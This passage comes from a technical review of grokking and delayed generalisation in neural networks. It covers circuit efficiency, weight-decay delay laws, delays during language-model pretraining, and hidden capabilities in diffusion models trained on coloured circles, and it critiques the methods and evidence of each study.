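where ‖θ‖ is the norm of the weights, meaning the length of the list of weights treated as a vector, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Once all the answers are right, the network can still lower its prediction loss by becoming more confident. That takes larger output scores, and larger scores usually take larger weights, which the penalty discourages. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores with small weights. If the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one, training can lower the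 total by strengthening the first and weakening the second, even though no training answer changes.

On this account, grokking requires that a general and a memorising circuit can both fit the training data, that the general one is more efficient, and that the network learns it more slowly. Varma and colleagues used a simulation to check that these conditions are sufficient. It had two fixed lookup tables, one general with strength w_G and one memorising with strength w_M. On a test question, the general table adds w_G to the score of the right answer and the memorising table adds w_M to the score of a wrong one. The answer therefore changes from wrong to right when w_G overtakes w_M, however smoothly the two strengths change. When they made the general table less efficient, the test loss never fell. When they made both tables equally fast to learn, the test loss fell from the start.

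The researchers built the two solutions into the simulation by hand, so it cannot show that real networks meet the conditions. To check that, they used predictions about dataset size. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so it should need larger weights as the dataset grows. A general circuit already gets new examples right, so it should need no change. There should then be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Training should favour memorisation below that size and generalisation above it.

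They tested this on one-layer transformers, mainly with addition modulo 113:

- **Efficiency.** To get networks that could only memorise, they trained on random answers. These networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores as the dataset grew. Networks that had generalised did not.
- **Ungrokking.** They took a network with 100% test accuracy and continued training it on only part of its data. When that part was small enough, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, although the network had seen no new examples. Plotted against the size of the remaining dataset, the fall was sharp, and it came at the same size whatever the strength of the weight decay. The theory implies this too, because the critical size depends only on which circuit is more efficient.
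- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, a network might settle on a mixture of the two circuits. In 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training examples, at least six ended with a late rise to middling test accuracy, in one case 83%.

Ungrokking is the most convincing of these results. As far as Varma and colleagues knew, nobody had reported it before they predicted it, and it counts against the idea that training moves at random among equally good solutions until it reaches a general one. Semi-grokking is weaker support, since it was rare and the theory allowed it but did not require it. The theory also does not explain why the general circuit takes so long to develop.

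### How long the delay lasts

A short calculation gives the simplest estimate of the delay. Suppose that once a network fits its training data, the gradient of the prediction loss is close to zero and only weight decay changes the weights. Each step then multiplies them by 1 − ηλ, so after t steps

‖θ(t)‖ ≈ ‖θ(0)‖ · exp(−ηλt).

If the network generalises when its norm has fallen from N_mem to N_gen, the delay is

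t = ln(N_mem / N_gen) / (ηλ).

If the weights have to shrink threefold, the logarithm is about 1.1, so with η = 0.001 the delay is about 1,100 steps for λ = 1 and 11,000 steps for λ = 0.1.

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) derives a law of the same form and tests it in 293 training runs. This version uses squared norms, which doubles the logarithm, but the law gives the delay only up to a constant factor. The table below compares the simple formula with the paper's runs on addition modulo 97, with ten seeds for each value of λ. The measured delays are calculated from the paper's normalised times.

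| Weight decay λ | ln(N_mem / N_gen) | Delay from the formula | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 9,700 steps | about 12,100 steps |
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 4,000 steps | about 4,200 steps |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 2,400 steps | about 2,100 steps |
| 1.0 | 1.14 | 1,100 steps | about 1,000 steps |

The formula is crude but surprisingly accurate, to within about 20%. Truong and colleagues note that networks with λ = 0.1 took only six times as long to generalise as those with λ = 1, not the ten times the formula predicts. But they count from the start of training, which includes the time needed to fit the data. The delay between fitting the data and generalising was about twelve times as long.

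Since the logarithm hardly varies between rows, the table mostly tests whether the delay is proportional to 1/λ. N_gen comes from networks that have already generalised, so the table does not show forecasts of the delay. When Truong and colleagues made their predictions at the moment of memorisation, they were off by 35% on average.

The assumption that only weight decay acts on the weights is slightly wrong. At λ = 1, pure decay would remove about 0.2% of the squared norm per step, but the measured drop was about 0.14%. The paper compares this figure with 0.1% and concludes that the optimiser speeds up the shrinkage. But 0.1% is the rate for the norm itself, and squaring doubles it, so the weights shrank more slowly than under pure decay, probably in part because the prediction loss was still pushing them to grow.

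The formula is less accurate in other cases. A learning rate ten times smaller should make the delay ten times longer, but the time to generalise rose from about 1,800 steps to about 100,000. For multiplication modulo 97, the formula gives a delay of about 1,600 steps from the measured norms, but the actual delay was about 3,300. With strong weight decay, many networks never generalised. At λ = 2 only three of ten did, all of them very late, and at λ = 5 none did, because the weights could no longer grow large enough to memorise the data first. At λ = 0.01 no network generalised within 15,000 steps, which is consistent with the formula, since it gives about 110,000 steps for a threefold shrinkage.

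### Grokking without weight decay

Neither circuit efficiency nor shrinking weights directly explains grokking in the original division run, which had no weight decay. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent itself may tend towards efficient circuits, and that weight decay adds to this effect. But Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without some form of regularisation, so whether grokking requires it appears to depend on the set-up.

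Recent work has found delayed generalisation without weight decay in models simple enough to solve on paper. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, study a classifier whose input contains one weak but perfectly reliable feature and hundreds of random ones. The random features can fit most of the training labels by coincidence, and the model learns to use them quickly. Let ε be the strength of the reliable feature, z the model's reliance on it, from 0 to 1, and q the part of the training labels that the random features cannot fit. Without weight decay, and after the quick initial fit,

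dz/dt ≈ 2εq · z(1 − z).

Growth is proportional to z, which starts tiny, and to ε, which is small, so the model takes a time of order 1/(εq) to rely on the right feature. As it does so, its dependence on the random features fades and test accuracy rises. Weight decay is not needed here and can do harm, because a decay of strength λ lowers the final value of z to 1 − λ/(εq), or to zero if that is negative. In an experiment with ε = 0.01, 400 examples and 360 random features, λ = 0.001 was enough to prevent generalisation.

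This model also shows that whether learning looks gradual can depend on the scale used to plot an internal measure. On a linear scale, z looks flat and then shoots up, but its logarithm climbs steadily throughout the plateau.

A linear classifier can generalize late even while its weights grow. In *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026) trained a model that computes w·x + b and classifies by the sign of the result. Late in training, the examples closest to the boundary dominate the gradient. If most of them belong to one class, they push b away from zero, its best value in this set-up, and test accuracy can get worse. The error fades only once w is large enough to make b unimportant, and w grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of training steps. Truong and colleagues proved that grokking requires weights to shrink, but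 their proof assumes weight decay, so it doesn't cover this case.

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, attribute the delay to uneven learning speeds. The gradient for a layer is a matrix that may be far larger in some directions than in others, so the network learns quickly along the large directions and very slowly along the small ones. If the general solution depends on a slow direction, the network learns it late. When they rescaled the gradient so that every direction had the same speed, networks learning modular addition generalised after a few passes through the data, without the long plateau. This may partly explain why the general circuit is slow to learn, a question Varma and colleagues left open. It also means that the long plateau depends on the optimiser as well as the task.

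The two models that can be solved on paper reproduce the delay between fitting and generalising, but neither has to learn anything like the trigonometric circuit for addition. They show that delayed generalisation can have several causes, but we can't tell from them which one caused the delay in the division run.

### Whether grokking is a phase transition

Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is gradual rather than sudden. Truong and colleagues call it a phase transition, even though they fit a smooth exponential curve to the shrinking weights. Much of this disagreement arises because the two groups vary different things.

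The account of grokking as gradual describes change within a single training run. Nanda and colleagues tracked one network and found that its restricted loss fell long before its test loss did. The ungrokking experiment instead compares networks after training, varying the number of training examples. Their test accuracy changes sharply around the critical dataset size, but this doesn't show that any one network changes quickly during training.

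In the theory of Varma and colleagues, grokking resembles a first-order transition. The memorising and general solutions are like two valleys, and dataset size determines which is deeper. The resemblance is incomplete because a strict first-order transition would leave a large system in one valley or the other, and the semi-grokking runs ended up in between. However, those networks were small, and the critical dataset size varied from seed to seed.

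In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) varied weight decay (λ) and measured the share of runs that generalised. In 210 runs on addition modulo 97, that share rose from almost none to almost all around λ = 0.016. At λ = 10 the networks collapsed, and all their attention heads showed identical patterns. The lower threshold is hard to interpret because the runs were limited in length. By the delay formula, shrinking the weights threefold at λ = 0.016 and a learning rate of η = 0.001 takes about 70,000 steps. Some of the networks that failed to generalise may have needed more steps, in which case the threshold would move with longer runs.

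Verma cites Bi and colleagues (2026), who apply finite-size scaling to grokking. Finite-size scaling is physicists' standard method for checking whether a transition sharpens in larger systems. Verma's own experiments cover networks from 0.8 million to 85 million weights, but he leaves open what type of transition they show.

There is less evidence of a sudden internal change over training time. Truong and colleagues measured the share of a network's output that lay outside the frequencies it finally used. This share was between 10% and 16% before generalisation and below 0.4% afterwards. They describe this as a sharp collapse, but they measured only every 500 steps, in runs that generalised between steps 1,600 and 2,000, so their data can't show how fast the share fell. At least 84% of the output already lay in the final frequencies before generalisation, so much of the structure was in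 place early, although Truong and colleagues attribute this to the transformer's natural preference for such frequencies.

So a sharp boundary in dataset size or weight decay is compatible with a general circuit that grows slowly in each run. The two views would conflict if restricted loss jumped during training, and jumped more sharply in larger networks. The measurements on modular addition suggest that it does not jump, but they come from small networks and a task whose solution researchers could write down exactly.

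## Delayed generalisation in language-model pretraining

Unlike the networks in grokking experiments, a language model is trained on most of its text only once, and no part of that text is a labelled training set with matching test questions. Two research groups have still looked for delayed generalisation in pretraining, one in a model with 7 billion weights and the other in models 50 to 200 times smaller. Both found delays, but their evidence for sudden change is weak.

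### What counts as memorised after a single pass

In grokking, the delay is the time between a model fitting its training questions and correctly answering held-out ones. Neither point is clearly defined in pretraining. The model learns to predict the next token, while benchmarks test whether it can solve problems or pick answers, so a gap between training loss and benchmark score may come from the change of task. Web text is also a mixture, and the loss on mathematics may settle at a different time from the loss on novels.

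What counts as fitting an example is also unclear. Li, Fan and Zhou treat a passage as memorised once its loss is low and stable, both in *Where to find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) and in a revised version, *Grokking in Pretraining?* (2026). But they point out that this can happen before the model has trained on the passage, because it has learned from similar text. In a grokking experiment, a low loss on an example the network had never seen would count as generalisation.

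### Ten checkpoints of OLMoE

Li and colleagues studied OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model that Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) describe in *OLMoE*. Each layer has 64 small MLPs, called experts, in place of one large MLP. A router selects 8 of them for each token, so the model uses only 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion weights per token. It was trained on 5.1 trillion tokens, and roughly the last fifth of them repeated earlier text.

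Li and colleagues took ten checkpoints, about 120,000 steps apart, from step 5,000 to step 1,100,000. They sampled 10,000 pretraining passages in each of four domains: mathematics, code, commonsense and organic chemistry. A passage with loss ℓ(t) counts as memorised from the first checkpoint after which it always satisfies

ℓ(t) ≤ ε and |ℓ(t) − ℓ(T)| ≤ δ,

where T is the last checkpoint. They set δ to 0.05 and chose ε for each domain so that 20–25% of passages qualified before the end.

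"Memorised" is too strong a word here, because a model with a loss near the threshold ε could not recite the passage. In a robustness check on the chemistry data, ε ranged from 1.5 to 2.0. A loss of 1.5 per token means the model typically gives the right token a probability of 22%, and a loss of 2.0 means 14%.

On the test side, a question counts as generalised from the first checkpoint after which the model keeps answering it correctly, with at most one later error. Li and colleagues grouped passages by when the model memorised them and questions by when its answers became stable. They then used a separate model to measure how similar the groups were in meaning, and paired each group of passages with one group of questions so that the total similarity was as high as possible. They show four pairs, all from mathematics:

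| Passages memorised at step | Matched questions stable at step | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

In every pair, the loss is flat before accuracy leaps to nearly 100%. Both features follow from the sorting. A memorised passage is defined as one whose loss stays flat. Every question in the 490,000-step group must have been wrong at the previous checkpoint, or it would belong to an earlier group, and it must be right at nearly every checkpoint from then on. Even if the model's answers alternated between right and wrong, with right answers slowly becoming more common, sorting the questions by their last change from wrong to right would still produce a leap in every group. These curves are therefore not evidence of a jump.

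The delays are somewhat better evidence because they grew from the first group of passages to the fourth. If the pairing were random and the question groups were spread evenly over the checkpoints, the average delay would shrink from about 550,000 steps to about 180,000. Positive delays alone are unsurprising, because early groups of passages can hardly be paired with earlier questions. Li and colleagues conclude that harder material takes longer both to memorise and to generalise from. The delays could also grow if the matching paired difficult passages with difficult questions, even if memorising the passages didn't help the model answer the questions. Four pairs from one training run are too few to distinguish these explanations.

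The results also depend on fine-tuning. OLMoE's raw checkpoints follow instructions poorly, so Li and colleagues briefly fine-tuned each one before testing it. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, for three passes over a dataset. For mathematics, the dataset consisted of maths problems. Fine-tuning can change scores substantially. When Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned the finished OLMoE, with more data and a different recipe, its score on GSM8k, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 3.0% to 40.5%. A late improvement in Li and colleagues' tests might therefore mean that pretraining had produced the skill, or only that the checkpoint had become easier to fine-tune.

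The results for whole domains do not depend on sorting questions by outcome, but they still depend on the fine-tuning. Mathematics and code scores improved only after the model had memorised many more passages than it needed for the other domains. But memorisation does not always come first, since the 2025 version also mentions cases in which accuracy rose early and later declined, well before the model had memorised much.

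### Pathways that change while the loss stays flat

Li and colleagues also looked for an internal quantity that changes during the delay. A passage's pathway is the list of experts that process it, layer by layer. To construct it, they ranked the experts in each layer by their average routing weight over the passage and kept the top ones until these accounted for 70% of the total weight. They then computed two measures:

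- **Pathway distance** is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one passage's pathway into another's. It is low if the model processes different passages with the same experts.
- **Pathway consistency** concerns a single passage. Each expert has a vector in the router, and averaging these vectors by routing weight gives one vector e(ℓ) for layer ℓ. The score is C = 1 − the average of cos(e(ℓ), e(ℓ+1)) / m, where cos measures how closely two vectors point the same way and m is its largest value across the layers. A low C means that routing changes smoothly from layer to layer.

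Pathway distance was low at first, when most passages took nearly the same route. It rose as the model memorised passages, then fell gradually over hundreds of thousands of steps while the loss on those passages stayed flat. Routing also became smoother. Distance fell most steeply in the early layers but increased in the last layer. The changes were small, with the average distance staying between roughly 525 and 555 across all domains.

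This is a gradual internal change during a plateau, as in grokking, but the evidence is weaker than Nanda and colleagues had. Their restricted and excluded loss tracked a computation that they had shown to produce the answers. Nobody has shown that OLMoE's benchmark answers depend on passages sharing experts. One way to test this would be to force a late checkpoint to use the routes from an earlier one.

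General changes in routing might also explain the trend. According to Muennighoff and colleagues, up to about 60% of OLMoE's expert choices at step 5,000 already matched those of the finished model, and about 80% matched by 40% of the way through training. *FLAME-MoE* (2025) reports a similar pattern in another model, with agreement rising sharply over the first few thousand steps and steadily afterwards. So OLMoE's routing had probably gone through its fastest changes by the first of the ten checkpoints, and the pathway measures show the slower settling that followed. Li and colleagues did check for some general effects. The distance between mathematics and code passages showed no steady decline, and how evenly the router used the experts explained only about 6% of the variation in pathway distance, so the trend is unlikely to be a simple side effect of balancing the experts.

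The two measures tracked benchmark accuracy closely. Across the four domains, pathway distance correlated with accuracy at between −0.93 and −0.98, and consistency at between 0.92 and 0.99, presumably with the sign of C reversed. However, Li and colleagues included only checkpoints after accuracy had begun its lasting rise. The rank correlations they report match what four to six checkpoints per domain would give, and with so few points, any two quantities that drift steadily will correlate almost perfectly. Without the earlier checkpoints, the analysis also doesn't test whether pathways could have been used to predict the rise.

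To check whether the pattern held beyond OLMoE, the researchers trained a 55-million-weight mixture-of-experts model on about 25 billion tokens and tested it on commonsense questions without fine-tuning. Pathways again became more similar after memorisation, and both measures correlated with accuracy. This partly addresses the objection about fine-tuning, though not for mathematics or code. Their theoretical bound on test error, which tightens as routing becomes simpler, is less helpful because the proof assumes a one-layer model with a fixed router, and the router in these experiments changed during training.

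### Grammar in the first 2,000 steps

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) avoided fine-tuning by testing grammar, which can be measured from the probabilities a model assigns to sentences. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights on web text for 2,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. They tested the models on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail. A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. This tests whether the model recognises a concept such as grammatical number, but not whether it can manipulate that concept.

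The researchers used exposure as a substitute for a training set. In each pair they marked a critical phrase, the shortest stretch of words that contains the error and the context needed to spot it, such as "this sketches" versus "this sketch". A pair was exposed if either version of the phrase occurred word for word in the text from those 2,000 steps, and unexposed otherwise. The lag is the number of steps from when the exposed group reaches 80% accuracy to when the unexposed group does. The table shows the results for three seeds of the 60-million-weight model.

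| Phenomenon (correct and incorrect example) | Exposed / unexposed pairs | Lag in steps, by seed | Seeds with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement 1 (this sketch / this sketches) | 873 / 127 | 500, 200, 100 | 2 of 3 |
| Subject–verb agreement 1 (Paula references / Paula reference) | 383 / 617 | 500, 300, 400 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject–verb agreement 2 (students perform / student perform) | 476 / 524 | 300, 900, 80% not reached | 2 of 2 |
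| Irregular participles (the mushroom went / gone bad) | 234 / 766 | 500, 600, 500 | 3 of 3 |
| "There" with raising verbs (there is soon / willing to be) | 254 / 681 | 500, 400, 400 | 3 of 3 |
| Determiner–noun agreement 2 | 883 / 117 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 of 3 |

The p-values come from randomly splitting the same pairs 1,000 times into groups of the same sizes. A p-value of 0.01 means that about one split in a hundred produced a lag at least as long as the real one. In most runs, chance differences between the groups are therefore unlikely to explain the lag.

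Muckatira and colleagues' headline result covers five phenomena, but they dropped a sixth because it showed no lag, so five out of six is the fairer count. They started with 67 datasets and removed 19 that the models learned too early, 27 on which accuracy never reached 80%, and others that didn't suit the method. They also removed datasets on which the unexposed group never reached 80%, and some of those might have shown even longer lags. The results show that such lags occur in early training, but not how common they are across English grammar.

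It's also unclear that exposure caused the lag. A phrase that occurs word for word in a modest amount of web text probably consists of common words, and models learn common words sooner. The random splits can't rule this out, because they spread common and rare phrases evenly across the groups, just as they do exposed and unexposed ones. A phrase also counts as exposed if it appears anywhere in the run, so one that first appeared at step 1,900 is already counted as exposed at step 300. Muckatira and colleagues cite work that found word frequency had only a small effect on grammar tests, but that work studied fully trained models. A better test would train two models on the same text, with chosen phrases removed from one copy, and compare their accuracy on the same sentence pairs.

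### Changes inside the grammar models

Muckatira and colleagues computed a concept direction for grammaticality from the final-layer activations of the exposed pairs and used it to score unexposed sentences. For three phenomena, the direction became clearly better at separating correct from incorrect sentences during training. For irregular participles it already worked early in training, and for the second kind of subject–verb agreement it stayed near chance, although the models learned that contrast too. Accuracy can therefore improve without this measure improving. The activation differences within sentence pairs also spread over more independent directions during training, but the number of directions fluctuated during the lag.

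Attention changed more. Between step 100 and the step at which unexposed accuracy reached 80%, one head increased the weight from a noun such as "sketch" to its determiner "this" by 0.81. The largest increases for the other phenomena were between 0.35 and 0.63. Each of these figures comes from the head with the largest increase out of 64, and the weight fell in many of the others. In several examples the two words are adjacent, so a head that had only learned to attend to the previous token would also show a large increase. The researchers didn't disable any heads to see whether accuracy fell.

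All these changes took place while the models were learning almost everything else. The training loss fell from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.91 at step 600 and 4.00 at step 2,000. Unlike networks that grok, these models were nowhere near fitting their training data when the lag began. The number of bits needed to encode unexposed phrases also dropped mostly during the lag, but the early fall in overall loss weakens this finding. About three-quarters of the fall in overall loss after step 100 had also happened by step 600.

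Most of the accuracy curves rise slowly. In the one seed for which Muckatira and colleagues list several thresholds, unexposed accuracy on the "there" sentences reached 70% at step 800, 75% at step 1,100 and 80% at step 1,400. At that pace, a lag of 400 steps corresponds to a gap of only about seven percentage points between the two groups. Unexposed accuracy rose faster for the first kind of subject–verb agreement, from below 70% at step 500 to at least 80% at step 600. The average difference in log-probability between correct and incorrect sentences, a continuous measure, changed less abruptly. It grew by 0.56 between steps 400 and 500 and by 0.73 between steps 500 and 600, so much of the apparent speed came from sentence pairs crossing the threshold from wrong to right.

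## Sudden control over concepts in a controlled experiment

Park and colleagues made training images of coloured circles and left one combination out. They then looked for the training step at which the model became able to draw the missing circle. They base their contrast with grokking on this experiment.

### Concept space and concept signal

A concept space treats the list z of independent concept values as coordinates, with one axis for each concept. A process G turns each point into an image, so (blue, small) becomes a picture of a small blue circle. Park and colleagues assume that the image also determines the concept values. A model has the capability to alter colour if it can move from any training class along the colour axis alone.

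The concept signal measures how strongly the image changes when a concept changes:

σᵢ = |∂G(z)/∂zᵢ|

Bright red and bright blue give colour a strong signal, while two similar purples give it a weak one. The signal affects learning because the training loss is a squared error. A model that ignores a concept can do little better than predict an image halfway between the two versions, so its squared error grows with the square of the gap between them. Doubling the contrast between red and blue roughly quadruples the error from ignoring colour.

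### Training on three kinds of circle

The network in this experiment is a diffusion model. During training, a program adds random noise to an image, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy image and a description of the original. To generate a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. The description consists of four numbers rather than words. One number gives the size, and the other three give the amounts of red, green and blue. "Prompting" means giving the model these numbers.

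Park and colleagues trained the model on 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles, placed at random on a 32-by-32-pixel grid. They then tested it on small blue circles. They used a separate classifier to identify the colour and size of the circles in the model's images, and this classifier made no mistakes on its own held-out images. A full run took 20,000 steps, or about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, which made many runs practical.

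The training images do not require the model to treat colour and size separately. A model that drew every small circle red would fit them perfectly, so drawing small blue circles correctly goes beyond what the loss requires.

Park and colleagues varied the contrast between the two colours and the difference between the two sizes. They measured learning speed as the inverse of the number of steps the model needed to reach 80% accuracy on the missing class. The model learned each concept faster when its signal was stronger, and it learned the concept with the stronger signal first.

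### A path that turns

Early in training, when asked for a small blue circle, the model generates something close to a class in its training data. It generates a small red circle if size has the stronger signal, or a large blue one if colour does. Park and colleagues call this concept memorisation. The outputs become both small and blue only later in training.

Park and colleagues plotted the classifier's average score for "blue" against its average score for "small" at successive checkpoints. When size has the stronger signal, the path first moves towards the corner for small red circles, then turns sharply towards the corner for small blue ones. The more unequal the signals, the closer the path comes to the wrong corner and the longer it takes to leave. The turn appears in single seeds as well as in the average over five. It is not clearly visible in the loss and accuracy curves, and they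 regard this as an advantage of plotting in concept space.

The turn is weak evidence of sudden learning, though, because the plot has no time axis. Suppose the score for size after time t is 1 − e^(−t) and the score for colour is 1 − e^(−t/10). At t = 3, size is at 95% and colour at 26%. Plotting one score against the other gives a curve that runs mostly along the size axis and then bends towards the colour axis, even though neither score ever speeds up. A corner like this appears whenever the model has almost finished learning one concept before it makes much progress on the other.

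Park and colleagues also describe the turn with a small equation in which the outputs move towards a target and the target itself moves. Let z₁ be the score for blue and z₂ the score for small, and suppose size has the stronger signal. Then

dz₁/dt = (d(t) − z₁)/a

dz₂/dt = a·(1 − z₂)

d(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−(t − t̂)))

Here a depends on how unequal the two signals are, and a value above 1 makes size move faster than colour. The target for size is 1 from the start. The target for colour, d(t), begins near 0, so at first the outputs move towards small red circles. It is at 5% three time units before t̂ and at 95% three units after. (The printed version of the equation gives the false target to the concept with the stronger signal, but the accompanying text gives it to the weaker one, as here.)

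The simulated paths resemble the real ones, including which way they curve. But the researchers put the switch and its time t̂ into the equation by hand. The equation describes the shape of the path, but it can't explain why the target moves or show whether anything in the network changes that fast.

### Three ways to request the missing circle

Attempts to make earlier checkpoints draw small blue circles provide better evidence. Park and colleagues suspected that the model could already draw them at the turn, but that the ordinary prompt did not yet trigger the ability. They tested five runs in three ways, using one setting with fairly weak colour contrast.

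| Method | What the researchers changed | Result in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | Nothing: blue is (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) in red, green and blue | Some runs near 100% after about 8,000 steps, others fail |
| Latent intervention | More of the "blue" component and less of the "large" one inside the network | All runs succeed from about 6,000 steps |
| Overprompting | A stronger blue in the prompt, up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95) | All runs succeed from about 6,000 steps |

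The latent intervention acts on h, the vector that the network computes from the four numbers. To find the blue component, the researchers computed the vector for a very strong blue and projected h onto its direction. They found the component for "large" in the same way, and then used

h′ = h + α·h_blue − β·h_large

with four values of α, from 0.1 to 4, and four of β, from 0.1 to 1. For overprompting, they tried five strengths of blue and reported the best result. Since the weakest of the five is the ordinary prompt, overprompting could hardly come out worse. But reporting the best of several attempts also makes the early failures more informative, because before about step 6,000 none of the five strengths worked reliably.

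So the model could draw small blue circles about 2,000 steps before any run did so with ordinary prompts, and some runs had the ability but never showed it with such prompts. Both interventions began to work at about the same step in all five runs, and that step coincided with the turn in concept space. From this, Park and colleagues proposed their hidden-capability hypothesis, that generative models learn hidden capabilities suddenly and consistently during training, but ordinary prompts may not bring them out.

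The researchers also tested which part of the network kept the ordinary prompt from working. A small MLP module converts the four numbers into h. They copied this module from the final checkpoint into earlier ones and gave the model the ordinary prompt. In some runs, small blue circles then appeared at about the step where the interventions had started to work. This suggests that the rest of the network could already produce them by then and that later training mainly improved the translation of the prompt. In other runs, the swap did not help. The main text links success to runs whose final checkpoint responds to ordinary prompts, which makes sense because copying a module that never learned the translation would not help. The appendix concludes only that the module and the rest of the network might learn separately in some runs.

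Another check used classifier-free guidance, a standard way of making diffusion models follow their prompts more closely. The network predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without, and the program exaggerates the difference:

prediction = f(x | no prompt) + w·(f(x | h) − f(x | no prompt))

Park and colleagues reasoned that if the ability grew gradually, a large w would bring it out early and smooth out the turn. The turn remained at every w they tried, and guidance helped only after it. This evidence against gradual growth isn't decisive, because while the prompt for a small blue circle still yields a mostly red one, exaggerating the prompt's effect may just make the circle redder.

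### Faces and masked prompts

Park and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds outside drawings of circles by training the same kind of model on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as gender and smiling. They trained for 2 million steps on each of two pairs of concepts.

For gender and smiling, they trained the model on smiling men and on men and women who were not smiling, with 30,000 photographs per class, then asked it to generate smiling women. The outputs first moved towards women who were not smiling and then turned, as with the circles. The main text reports that the model learned to generalise, but the appendix says that it had not fully done so by the end of training, and that improving on one concept made it worse on the other.

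For gender and hats, the model never learned to produce women with hats from an ordinary prompt, and its outputs ended up near women without hats. Latent interventions did produce women with hats, with accuracy rising at around step 500,000. Prompting alone would have missed this ability. The result is weaker evidence of how quickly the ability emerged, because the concepts in face images are not neatly independent, and on a run of 2 million steps even a rise over tens of thousands of steps looks steep.

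Real prompts also leave out details, such as the fact that a strawberry is red. Park and colleagues show an image generator responding to "yellow strawberry" with a picture that includes a red one. They reproduced this with circles and triangles by hiding the word "red" in some of the prompts for red triangles, then asking for a blue triangle. As they masked more prompts, the model took longer to learn, and the colour of the final triangle shifted gradually from blue through purple to red.

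A second toy equation models this by changing the target for colour from 1 to 1 − sα, where α is the percentage of masked prompts and s = 0.01. With half the prompts masked, the target is 0.5, halfway between red and blue. In experiments with this much masking, three of five runs still failed after 2,000 steps when given the ordinary prompt. With overprompting, the model reached 100% after about 1,000 steps.

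### Whether the ability grew gradually

One of the two reasons Park and colleagues give for separating their result from grokking is that their test is out of distribution. In modular addition, the held-out pairs are a random sample of the same table as the training pairs, and every number normally appears in training with many partners. In their experiment, a whole region of concept space is missing from training. This makes the model's task different, but it has no bearing on how quickly the model learns it.

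Park and colleagues' other reason concerns speed. They argue that the diffusion model's ability to manipulate concepts appears suddenly, even in its internal representations. In grokking, by contrast, progress measures show the general solution forming long before the test score rises.

They inferred this from the accuracy of the outputs after an intervention, and that score can jump even if the underlying mechanism changes slowly. An image counts as correct only if the classifier judges both its colour and its size to be right, so the score has two cut-offs and multiplies two skills together. Nanda and colleagues worked out how a model does addition, but nobody has worked out this diffusion model's method.

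Grokking might look similar if tested this way. Nanda and colleagues' restricted loss also comes from an intervention that brings out a solution the network does not yet rely on. If they had measured accuracy instead of loss, they might have reported a hidden capability that appeared abruptly before the test score rose.

A simple alternative shows how gradual growth could produce the circle results. Suppose that when asked for a small blue circle, the model moves the colour away from red by a fraction g of the distance requested, and that g rises slowly during training. On a scale of blue minus red, the red circles are at −0.2, the ordinary blue prompt is at 0.2 and the strongest overprompt is at 0.9. If the classifier switches from red to blue at zero, then

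- the ordinary prompt works once −0.2 + 0.4g > 0, so g must exceed 0.5;
- the strongest overprompt works once −0.2 + 1.1g > 0, so g must exceed about 0.18.

Suppose g starts at 0.24% and follows an S-shaped curve, dg/dt = r·g(1 − g), with r = 0.00075 per step. It then passes 0.18 at about step 6,000 and 0.5 at about step 8,000, the two times that Park and colleagues observed. Because two numbers were chosen to match two observations, the match is not evidence for this account, but the observations don't rule it out either. The account would also explain the runs that only interventions could rescue if g levelled off at, say, 0.3 in them. The purple triangles show that these models can have partial control over colour.

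If g grew gradually, stronger interventions should start to work earlier than weaker ones. Park and colleagues tried several strengths, so plotting a separate curve for each would largely settle the question. If every strength began to work at the same step, this kind of gradual growth would be hard to defend. Two different methods did start working at the same time, but this is only weak evidence against gradual growth because the reported overprompting scores combine all the strengths.

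A continuous internal measure would help too. An earlier workshop paper by Park, Okawa and colleagues, *Hidden Learning Dynamics of Capability before Behavior in Diffusion Models*, suggests embedding disentanglement as a candidate in its abstract. The full paper uses intervention accuracy to draw its contrast with grokking.

The paper also proposes that concept learning is a "well-controlled phase transition", in the loose sense of the term. Park and colleagues varied the number of channels per layer from 64 to 512 and saw no qualitative change in their results, but did not report whether the transition became sharper with more channels.

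The contrast also assumes that grokking is gradual, which it need not be. Žunkovič and Ilievski study two solvable models in which grokking is a phase transition to zero test error, and they calculate its exact critical exponents, the numbers that describe how a quantity behaves close to a transition.

### The swing-by theory

*Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from an overlapping team, analyzes the circle task mathematically. It starts from the observation that a good generator copies its input in concept space. If the request is (blue, small), a perfect classifier should label the generated image (blue, small).

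They therefore replaced images with points. Each concept k has its own axis, and its training data cluster around a point at distance μₖ along that axis. This distance represents the concept signal, while the cluster's spread, σₖ, here measures the variety in the data. The test point combines all the concepts, like the small blue circle. The model has to learn to output whatever point it receives.

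For a network with a single linear layer, started from very small weights, the output on axis k at the test point is approximately

μₖ·(1 − e^(−aₖt)), where aₖ = σₖ² + μₖ²/s

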